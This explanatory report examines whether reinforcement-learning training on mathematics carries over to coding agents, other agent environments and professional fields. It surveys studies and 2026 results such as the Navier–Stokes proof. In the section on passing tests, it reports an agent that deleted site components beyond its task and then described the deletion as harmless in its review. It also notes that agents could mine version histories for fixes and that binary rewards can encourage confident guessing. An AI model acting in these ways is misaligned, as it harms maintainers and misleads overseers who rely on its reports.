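All six scores rose, and four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected their training tasks. Counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one benchmark, the researchers found that a pooled gain this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The individual gains are less certain because each comes from one run of one trained model, and on SWE-Marathon the model solved only five tasks, up from one. The researchers took the starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from public leaderboards. When they ran the untrained model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5%, which would make the gain larger.

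The trained model also needed fewer steps on DeepSWE, a median of 98 compared with 150 before training. To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved. The untrained model typically built most of a feature but left out one requirement, or tested only the cases its code already handled. In one task, a setting had to work for both named and unnamed functions. The untrained model handled and tested only unnamed functions, so it passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. The trained model started with the example in the specification that used a named function.

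The researchers concluded that the model had learned how to finish work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. This is plausible, but they chose the pairs from the trained model's new successes. Reading the tasks it newly failed would show whether the same habits ever did harm.

An earlier result from the same group is more relevant to mathematics, because the training contained no programming. Mehta and colleagues report that training on long office tasks with several tools raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Office work shares little subject matter with programming, but both require keeping track of a long job and acting on what the tools return. Contest mathematics requires neither, so it may carry over less well than office work, even though its reasoning is closer to that of code. Training a copy of the model on mathematics with the same budget would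 test this.

### Between unrelated environments

Outside coding, training in one agent environment often hurts performance in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B by RL in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the other three. ALFWorld has household chores described in text, SciWorld has similar tasks in a laboratory, and WebShop is an online shop. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

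The base model had almost no success in SciWorld, so the researchers first trained it briefly with SFT. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after that warm-up and after further RL in each environment, averaged over three runs.

| RL environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
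| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each model improved a lot in the environment where it trained, but all twelve scores in the other environments fell. The researchers also ran the experiment without SciWorld or the SFT warm-up. Four of the six scores in the other environments fell, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less. The largest losses were in WebShop, where the score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% after training on Sokoban and to 15.2% after training on ALFWorld.

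Training on a similar task didn't prevent scores from falling. ALFWorld and SciWorld are similar, but training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score further (to 10.0%) than training on the Sokoban puzzle did (to 13.0%). Liu and colleagues suggest that training transfers better from environments that give the agent more text to process and require longer plans. They tested the first idea by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, and the combined score in the other environments improved in every comparison they report. With training in ALFWorld, the added details raised the WebShop score from 15.2% to 23.8%, still well below its score before training. They acknowledge that their ranking is tentative because it covers only four environments.

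Step-by-step thinking usually limited the losses. After ALFWorld training, the warmed-up model completed 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned before acting, and 1.0% when it had trained and answered without reasoning. Thinking made much less difference in the training environment, and in one comparison the version without it did slightly better on ALFWorld, 77.0% against 73.0%. If mathematics training helps agents by strengthening their reasoning, testing them on the tasks they trained for could miss much of the benefit.

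The contrast with Surge AI's result probably comes from both the breadth of training and the size of the model. Mehta and colleagues trained a very large model on many different projects and tested it on work that used a similar loop of reading, editing and running code. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on one narrow environment at a time. Li and colleagues had also trained a small model narrowly, on Countdown puzzles, which severely damaged its coding ability. Neither Mehta's group nor Liu's varied size and breadth separately.

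### From software back to mathematics

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) tested for transfer in the other direction, training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by RL on software changes alone and then evaluating it on mathematics and other tasks. The training data came from GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and the issues they addressed. The researchers used only changes that the projects had accepted and excluded every project used in SWE-bench.

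They compared text so that they didn't have to run tests. The model saw an issue and the full contents of the files that the developers had changed, plus some related files they hadn't changed, and proposed an edit. An unreadable answer earned −1. Otherwise the reward was a score between 0 and 1 for the similarity between the model's edit and the developers' edit. A score like this is quick to compute but crude. Suppose the correct line is "return total / count" and the model writes "return total * count". Nineteen of the twenty characters match, so a character-by-character comparison gives the wrong line 0.95. A correct fix written in a different way could score much lower.

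Even so, the trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Wei and colleagues generated 500 candidate edits for each issue and used tests the model wrote to help choose one, so the figure can't be compared with a single attempt by an agent. They also report better scores on all five kinds of task outside the training data: writing functions, using code libraries, reasoning about code, mathematics and general knowledge. A copy trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse on these tasks on average.

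This doesn't single out mathematics as a source of general reasoning, because practice on real code changes also carried over, even though the reward only measured how closely the model's change resembled the real one. The starting model may matter as much as the subject, since Llama 3.3 had been tuned to follow instructions but not trained to reason at length. Almost any RL that rewards working through a problem could have brought out some of the same ability, as ordinary conversation prompts did in Yin and colleagues' control. The SFT comparison doesn't rule this out.

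The model also never had to explore a project during RL, because the prompt already contained the files. At test time, a fixed sequence of prompts led it through finding files, writing tests and proposing edits. Wei and colleagues present its success at the steps it hadn't practised as further transfer, but following a fixed sequence is easier than deciding what to look at next.

### Passing tests and mergeable work

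All these software scores depend on automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to merge a change, and also considers whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

Tests can miss serious damage. In one of the Surge AI tasks, the agent had to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without removing visible elements or the code that recorded visits. The untrained model eliminated the shifting partly by deleting two components, and its final review described the deletion as harmless. A test that measured only the shifting would have passed this change. The experts wrote extra hidden tests of existing behaviour for about half of the 1,000 project tasks, presumably because the projects' own tests left gaps.

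Agents can also pass a test without working out the fix themselves. Wang and colleagues deleted the projects' version histories before testing, because an agent could otherwise search earlier changes for information about the solution. The final score doesn't show how an agent reached its fix, which a maintainer would want to know.

Test scores can also understate how useful an attempt is. Among the untrained Kimi model's 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the attempts broke no existing test. In one case, the agent built nearly all of a feature with 20 listed requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. The change failed 16 of 137 tests and scored zero, although a programmer could have fixed it quickly. It might have been more useful to a maintainer than a tangled change that passed.

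Pass rates on single issues are also weak evidence of performance on larger jobs. The same untrained model solved 60.1% of SWE-Bench Pro but only one of SWE-Marathon's 20 complete systems.

Mathematics training may affect an agent's ability to pass tests differently from its ability to write changes that maintainers accept. Longer and more careful reasoning could plausibly help an agent find the cause of a bug, and so pass more tests. But contest mathematics offers no practice at keeping a change small or following a project's conventions. To measure the effect on acceptance, maintainers could review passing changes from an agent before and after mathematics training, without knowing which version wrote them. Wei and colleagues' reward came closest to using maintainers' judgement, since people had accepted every reference edit, but it rewarded similarity to an accepted change rather than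 acceptance itself.

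## Does it help in science, law, medicine and other fields without strict rules?

Software projects come with tests, but in fields such as law and medicine, researchers measure progress mostly with exam questions that have fixed answers. These questions cover only the part of professional work that a program can grade.

The most direct evidence on these fields comes from *Breaking Barriers*, by Chuxuan Hu of the University of Illinois and colleagues. They call mathematics and code "structured" because solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation, and they call questions in law, medicine and finance "knowledge-intensive" because these require background knowledge and judgement about incomplete information. They surveyed released models and then ran a controlled experiment to see whether RLVR on one kind of problem helps with the other.

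### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in April 2025. They narrowed 466 candidates to 12 models with public RL training data, then added related models, mostly of other sizes, to reach 18. They compared each with its starting model on 16 tests: four of mathematics, seven of code and five that depend on knowledge. The knowledge tests were PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (legal reasoning), FinBench (financial problems) and TabFact (checking whether a claim is true).

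The 14 models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge tests.

Those averages include some extreme results. One 14-billion-parameter model gained about 42 points across the knowledge tests, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost about 27. These changes probably reflect whether the scoring program could read the models' answers, not what the models knew. On TabFact, where guessing true or false would score about 50%, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.3% before training and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.1% after it.

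The median model is a better guide because a few such cases barely affect it. These medians come from the published scores and weight every test in a group equally.

| Tests | Published average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +11.08 | about +3 |
| Code | +5.82 | about +2 |
| Knowledge | −0.27 | about −0.4 |

The typical model still gained nothing on law, medicine and finance. But its gains on mathematics and code were also small, so the contrast is much weaker than the averages suggest.

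The survey offers little evidence on whether training in these fields improves mathematics. Hu and colleagues report that models trained on knowledge-heavy data gained 21.40 points on mathematics. But only two of the 18 models had trained on such a subject, finance, and both got worse at mathematics. One of them, Fin-o1-14B, fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on the 2024 AIME. The reported gain must come from other models, perhaps those trained on chat or on following instructions.

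### One small model, three kinds of practice

The released models differed in their data, algorithms and starting points. To remove those differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one area (mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects), for one pass with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives the results on 11 of the 16 tests, in percent.

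| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
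| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

To decide which changes were real, Hu and colleagues compared the odds of a correct answer before and after training. A model that scores 74.7% on GSM8K gets about 2.95 questions right for every one it gets wrong, and at 78.9% it gets 3.74 right. Dividing 3.74 by 2.95 gives an odds ratio of 1.27, and any ratio above 1 means improvement. A standard procedure, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, makes this comparison within each benchmark and combines the results, so a mix of easy and hard benchmarks doesn't distort them. It then estimates how often a ratio this far from 1 would arise by chance if training had changed nothing.

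The mathematics-trained copy had a ratio of 1.19 on mathematics and 0.93 on all the other tests together, a gain of 3.13 points and a loss of 1.81. Chance is unlikely to explain either result. Despite the overall loss outside mathematics, the copy improved on six of the seven code tests. The statistical test overstates the certainty of the mathematics result, because Hu and colleagues ran the two smallest contests 16 times and counted every attempt. Sixteen attempts at each of 30 problems carry less information than 480 different problems would.

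On the knowledge tests, nearly all of the loss comes from FinBench, where the copy's score fell by 7.3 points. It gained 2.0 points on PubMedQA and 1.0 on TabFact, lost 2.8 on MedQA and stayed level on LegalBench, an average change of about zero across those four. The other two copies also lost points on FinBench, and the one that had practised on knowledge-heavy questions lost the most of the three.

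The same thing happened in the survey. A model that the company Zyphra trained on mathematics and code, from the same starting point, dropped from 52.0% to 26.6% on FinBench while improving on the other four knowledge tests. DeepCoder-14B dropped from 72.0% to 50.0% on FinBench, and its law and medicine scores hardly changed. When the score on one test falls that far and scores on related tests hold steady, the most likely cause is how the models give their answers or how long their responses need to be to reach them.

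A bigger problem is that direct training also failed. The knowledge copy's average reward rose by 71% during training, so it learned to answer questions like those it practised on. But its scores on the five knowledge tests fell by 2.8 points on average, twice as much as the mathematics copy's. Because direct training produced no gain on these tests, we can't calculate what share of that gain mathematics training recovered. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to improve so small a model in these fields than of how well mathematics substitutes for practice in them.

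The small model may also have had too little medical knowledge. It scored 26.1% on MedQA's multiple-choice questions before training, which is probably little better than chance. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model scored 78.1%.

### A second starting model and longer training

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with another starting model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. This model made a small but statistically significant improvement on tests outside mathematics, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Contest mathematics can't teach that much medicine, so the model had most likely learned to state its chosen answer properly.

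As Hu and colleagues stress, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere was about 5 points for both models. But the gap can be the same whether a model improved or got worse in the other fields.

They also followed a run through two passes of the data and tested it every 100 steps. The gap grew as training went on.

| Training steps | Change on mathematics | Change on other tests | Gap |
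|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 2.06 |
| 600 | +4.53 | −0.92 | 5.45 |
| 1,000 | +5.26 | −1.43 | 6.68 |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 | 6.19 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the widening gap to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training problems. However, most of the widening came from the rising mathematics score. Scores elsewhere fell by less than 1.5 points, and the gap levelled off after the first pass.

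This longer run also gives a rough idea of how much results vary. After one pass, its MedQA score had risen from 26.1% to 30.8%, whereas in the main experiment, with apparently the same settings, the score had fallen to 23.3%. A change of a few points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that training helped or hurt.

### Strict rules or familiar material

Hu and colleagues explain their results by the kind of reasoning each field requires. They had one strong model solve 1,470 test questions and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They compared the mixture of steps across fields using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixtures are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge fields, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge fields.

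This fits the transfer between mathematics and code, but it fits the failure of the knowledge copy less well. Practice on knowledge-heavy questions didn't improve knowledge scores, even though the average divergence between knowledge tests was only 0.19, about the same as between mathematics and code.

Cheng and colleagues instead attribute transfer to how much text about a field the starting model was trained on. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid from a list of clues, help separate the two explanations because they have stricter rules than any law exam but seldom appear in ordinary text. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6% on them. Cheng and colleagues' own model, which was trained on such puzzles among other tasks, scored 39.4%. The near-zero scores suggest that unreadable answers were part of the problem, but strict rules clearly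 didn't guarantee transfer.

Results on tables were mixed. On HiTab, which has questions about complex tables, the model trained on several fields scored 74.2% and the two mathematics models scored 54.1% and 50.4%. On FinQA, which has questions about financial data, the mathematics models did better, with 37.6% and 35.1% against 34.7%. FinQA questions usually end in a calculation, which may be why practice with tables brought no advantage. Cheng and colleagues give no starting scores for these tests, so the results can only be used to compare the finished models.

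In the controlled experiment, the model's LegalBench score stayed within half a point of where it started, whatever the model had practised on. This is no evidence that familiarity determines how much a field benefits. If it did, law and medicine should benefit more than logic puzzles, because the web is full of legal and medical writing.

### Science questions and the order of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured transfer among four fields: mathematics, science, knights-and-knaves logic and a mixture of other puzzles. They trained a separate copy of the raw Qwen3-4B model on 5,000 problems from each field. The share of the gain recovered can be calculated from their results.

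| Tested on | Gain after mathematics | Gain after direct training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | +8.95 | +27.28 | 33% |
| Knights and knaves | +9.01 | +76.56 | 12% |
| Other puzzles | +3.80 | +26.73 | 14% |

The 33% for science is too high. The starting model scored 10.7% on GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%, and the mathematics-trained copy reached only 19.6%. Most of its gain probably came from giving a readable answer choice more often. Training on logic or on puzzles raised the GPQA score further than mathematics did, by 13.4 and 18.5 points, although neither contains any science.

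Huan and colleagues' larger model is better evidence that training on mathematics helps in science, because it started well above chance on GPQA Diamond and still gained 15 points.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two fields in sequence. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%, roughly the score expected from guessing, while further training on logic or puzzles lowered it by less than a point. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%, but the improvement over science alone amounts to about five questions and could be chance. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave 40.0%.

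The 13-point fall is too large to dismiss. A model that has just practised writing numerical answers may stop naming an option on multiple-choice questions, or it may lose some of what it learned about science. Yang and colleagues don't separate these two explanations. In either case, a developer can address the problem by mixing the subjects during training or training on science last.

### Gains on general knowledge in a newer model

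The strongest result in favour of mathematics comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026). Its findings disagree with those of *Breaking Barriers*, although Zhu and Kang co-wrote both papers.

The researchers wanted to guarantee that a trained model hasn't merely memorized its practice problems. They relied on the idea that a very small change to a model has no room to store many answers. They first trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B with RL, then taught a second copy to match the trained model's word choices, adjusting only 3,984 numbers and rounding each to one of five values. For mathematics, the whole change fits in 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte.

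If C is the size of the change in bits, m the number of training questions and n the number of answers sampled for each, then with 95% confidence

$$\text{accuracy on new questions} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln 40}{2m}}$$

With 456,285 mathematics questions and 64 answers for each, the subtraction comes to about 8.6 points. (Measuring accuracy on a sample of the questions, as the study did, costs another two.)

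If the model never trained on a field, memorization is not a concern, so the terms containing C disappear and m becomes the number of test questions. With 4,096 questions, the subtraction is only about 2.4 points, so these cross-field guarantees are close to ordinary test scores with a safety margin.

Zhu and colleagues trained on mathematics, programming, database queries and general knowledge, the last of which included exam questions in medicine, law and other subjects. Only training on mathematics helped in all three other fields. It helped most with general knowledge, where the guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the starting model's measured accuracy, so the measured gain was probably about 28 points.

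Answer format could account for much of this. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, matched the stored answer exactly, and finished within 4,096 tokens. Practice on mathematics teaches a model to box its answers and to finish in time.

### Why the studies disagree

The results look more consistent when each is shown beside its starting score. For the two models from *Breaking Barriers*, the table shows the average score across the five knowledge tests.

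| Starting model | Test | Before | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | Five knowledge tests | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Five knowledge tests | 41.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, raw | GPQA | 10.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, raw | GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, raw | HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The distilled model already reasoned at length and gave readable answers, so mathematics training could add little of that kind, and the model gained nothing. Most of the models that gained had started out raw or weakly prepared. Zhu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model probably belongs in that group, given how strict their marking was.

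Huan and colleagues' model fits less neatly, because it gained 15 points on graduate science and under 3 on healthcare exams. The questions may explain the difference. Many GPQA problems in physics and chemistry require a chain of deductions or a calculation, while healthcare exams more often ask for a fact. If so, mathematics training helps with professional questions to the extent that the answers have to be worked out, and it should help more with a tax computation than with a question about which court hears an appeal. Researchers could test this by sorting the questions in LegalBench or MedQA into those two kinds and reporting the gain on each.

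### Other subjects also improve mathematics

*X-Reasoner* (2025) compares mathematics with medical questions as training data and calls mathematics an "anchor domain". It argues that mathematics problems draw out long, structured reasoning that may carry over to other fields, and its models did write longer answers to mathematics questions than to medical ones. But length is a weak sign of useful reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that models' answers grew longer during training on mathematics or science and shorter during training on code, logic or tables, while rewards rose in every case.

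Training on other subjects also improves mathematics, sometimes by nearly as much as training on mathematics does. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the MATH500 score by 24.2 points, and training on mathematics problems raised it by 25.7. In *Breaking Barriers*, the copy trained on knowledge gained about half as much on mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics.

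The clearest case is the conversation experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which the chat-trained copy nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on HumanEval. They ran four versions, varying the prompts (mathematics, web questions or conversation) and the source of the reward (an answer check or a reward model). In all four, the model improved on every mathematics and coding test, and by similar amounts. MATH500 scores rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%, and AIME scores from 7.7% to between 11.4% and 14.3%.

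Training on conversation improved the model's mathematical reasoning, and better formatting explains little of its gain on MATH500. Yin and colleagues sorted the answers marked wrong and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to about 20%, while correct answers with bad formatting were already rare before training.

The two copies differed much more on open-ended requests. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the conversation-trained copy scored 77.0 and the mathematics-trained copy 62.8, even after a correction that discounts long answers and decorative formatting. For this model, conversation was the better all-round training because it gave most of the benefit of mathematics training and also led to better replies to ordinary users.

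Zhu and colleagues report a partial exception. In their experiment, mathematics was the hardest field to improve by training on other fields, and training on database queries lowered the guaranteed mathematics score to 4 points below the starting model's accuracy. Their mathematics problems went up to International Mathematical Olympiad level, which may be too hard for general reasoning practice to help.

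### Following instructions and inventing facts

A model that got better at mathematics but ignored its user's instructions would be a poor legal assistant. The copy of the model that Huan and colleagues trained with RL kept its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but the scores of other models trained on mathematics have fallen considerably.

Cheng and colleagues scored several finished models on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and the training recipe seems to matter more than the subject. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL both used RL, concentrating on mathematics, to train 32-billion-parameter models from the same raw Qwen2.5 model. The first scored 38.3% and the second 55.3%. Without the raw model's score, it isn't clear whether one fell or the other rose, but the 17-point difference means that mathematics training doesn't have one fixed effect on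 following instructions.

The evidence on factual accuracy is thinner. The two relevant tests, TabFact and HaluEval, measure whether a model can recognize a false statement. The mathematics copy in *Breaking Barriers* gained one point on TabFact, and Huan and colleagues' RL copy gained five on HaluEval. Neither test counts the false statements in a model's own answers, which are what a doctor or lawyer would worry about.

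Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 may do some harm, because a model loses nothing by guessing instead of admitting ignorance, and each lucky guess makes confident guessing more likely in future. Guesses succeed far more often on multiple-choice questions than on contest mathematics, so training on science or medicine exams may encourage bluffing more than training on mathematics does. To measure this effect, researchers could ask a model open questions before and after training, including some beyond its knowledge, and count its false statements and the times it says that it doesn't know.

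## What do the leading laboratories' models show?

The controlled experiments on mathematics training used open models of modest size, but the most famous mathematical results of 2026 came from commercial systems whose size and training data are not public. OpenAI's researchers take those results as a sign that similar progress will soon come in biology, materials science and other fields. Their argument makes three claims, which need different evidence.

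### Method, skill and common cause

One claim is that reinforcement learning, as a method, will work in any field where developers can reward good answers. This could be true even if training in one field didn't improve a model's performance in another. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero (2017) used the same learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so practice at chess did not improve its play at Go.

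Another claim is that practice on mathematics makes a model more skilled at other tasks, such as finding a bug or weighing medical evidence. Only this claim is about transfer. A company could test it on a large model by leaving mathematics out of the training mix.

Mathematics and other fields may also improve together for a common reason, such as a larger model, more time to think, or training that mixes problems from every field. In that case, a developer could drop the mathematics problems and lose little coding ability.

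Most public evidence from the leading laboratories consists of gains in mathematics, code and science by bigger models trained on all three. These results show that the training method works in each field, but not that training on mathematics improved coding. Mistral's separate runs on mathematics and on code are a rare exception.

### Bubeck's argument from proofs

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the best-known argument that mathematical skill itself carries over. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* summarizes a podcast in which he made it. A proof requires consistent reasoning over hours, days or even years, and one mistake invalidates it. A system that can write long proofs must therefore be able to find and fix its own errors, and Bubeck expects that ability to be useful in any science.

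Self-correction matters a lot in long proofs. Suppose a proof has 500 steps and a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. Fewer than one proof in a hundred will be free of errors. If the model notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes as it goes, about 78 in a hundred will be error-free. Training that rewards only complete, correct proofs would therefore put a lot of pressure on a model to check its work.

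Most of the experiments on open models don't test this argument, because they rewarded only the final answer. If Bubeck is right, training on proofs might transfer better than those experiments suggest, but nobody has published a comparison of training on proofs with training on final answers.

Careful rereading can expose a gap in a proof, but errors in other work, such as a false assumption about a protein, may only show up in an experiment.

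Bubeck compares the models to students, who learn mathematics because it forces them to think logically, not because they will write proofs later. How much school mathematics teaches people to think logically is disputed, so the comparison adds little.

Bubeck also argues that progress in other sciences should follow because OpenAI's training methods are general. But a general method still needs a way to decide what to reward, and his argument doesn't include one for fields without answer keys.

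His colleague Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at UCLA, gave an example from his own work. Ryu used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimization theory in twelve hours over three evenings, after making no progress in more than 40 hours without it. He caught the model's errors and steered it towards promising ideas. The model was clearly useful, but a specialist supplied part of the self-correction that Bubeck attributes to mathematical training.

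### From specialized provers to general models

In 2024, the strongest mathematical systems were specialized. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in the formal language Lean and learned by reinforcement from those that Lean verified. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and solving some of them took up to three days.

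AlphaProof was trained with a stricter check than any model in the open experiments, because Lean rejects a proof with a single bad step. It is good evidence for the training method, but it could only produce Lean proofs, so it provides no evidence about whether its skill would transfer to tasks such as answering a legal question or a bug report.

General models overtook this approach within a year. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, also a general model, matched the score.

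In August 2025, OpenAI's system ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. In September, its models solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, where the best human team solved eleven. OpenAI said that it had not trained a model specifically for either event. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, reported that the unchanged Mathematical Olympiad model was also the company's best at competitive programming.

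Brown's report is the closest that OpenAI has come to public evidence that one skill serves both fields. It rules out the company having built separate systems for mathematics and code. However, the model had probably practised on a great many programming problems, since Mint describes OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024, as already particularly strong in both mathematics and coding. Its strong results in both fields therefore don't show that training in one helped with the other.

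The phrase "general-purpose" can mislead, because a model described that way may still have trained on millions of mathematics problems. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said that the result came from a general-purpose reasoning model and not from a system trained specifically for mathematics. The label means that OpenAI also trained the model on other things.

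General models have since taken over AlphaProof's speciality, writing proofs in Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic used a large group of agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of code. By November, its researchers could do the same in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026). This work shows a model combining mathematics with software engineering on a huge scale, but it is easier to check than ordinary software because Lean verifies each piece and no maintainer has to approve the style.

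### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a fluid can do this if a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem allows.

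OpenAI used a new internal model, still in training, that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. Some groups of agents tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. They could run code and read a stored copy of the web. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Its staff moved agents over from other problems and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra then translated it into Lean in another 17 hours.

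The work took about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent if 10,000 agents shared it equally. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The result also builds on the human ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to build a singularity by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

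Like a pass@k score with a very large k, a result on this scale shows what a system can achieve with a great many attempts, not how reliable the model is on one. Extra attempts help only when something can pick out the good one, as Lean can in mathematics. Nothing does that reliably for writing a business plan or interpreting conflicting medical trials, so a company couldn't get the same improvement there by running more agents.

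### How the claims had held up by December 2026

After the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on October 6. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release and says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The table also includes two results that involved Anthropic's staff, because they are relevant to how well general models do mathematics.

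| Result | Checks by early December 2026 | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Lean accepts the proof | Lean version differs from the written one; Clay's review continues |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | Most of the rest; three withdrawn, others corrected |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists accepted the Lean proof | Whether it meets the terms of the prize problem |
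| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November) | Two Lean organizations certified the statement and the proof | No written version in public |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | No complete outside check | A file of numerical data is missing |

The Clay institute said in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its review, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. Its prize rules require that a solution be in print for two years and be generally accepted among mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

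A Lean check supports a written claim only if the code matches that claim. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably right, but the computer did not check the proof in the paper.

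The Yang–Mills result shows a different kind of mismatch. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists mathematically and, separately, that it predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the existence proof on November 10 but did not claim to fully understand its 1,147 pages. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties of the theory. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he called OpenAI's description of the result extremely misleading. Checking the proof in Lean can't resolve this objection, because it concerns what OpenAI proved. After the written proof came out later that month, Woit reported in *The Shepherds Release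 the Flock* that he had found few new ideas in it.

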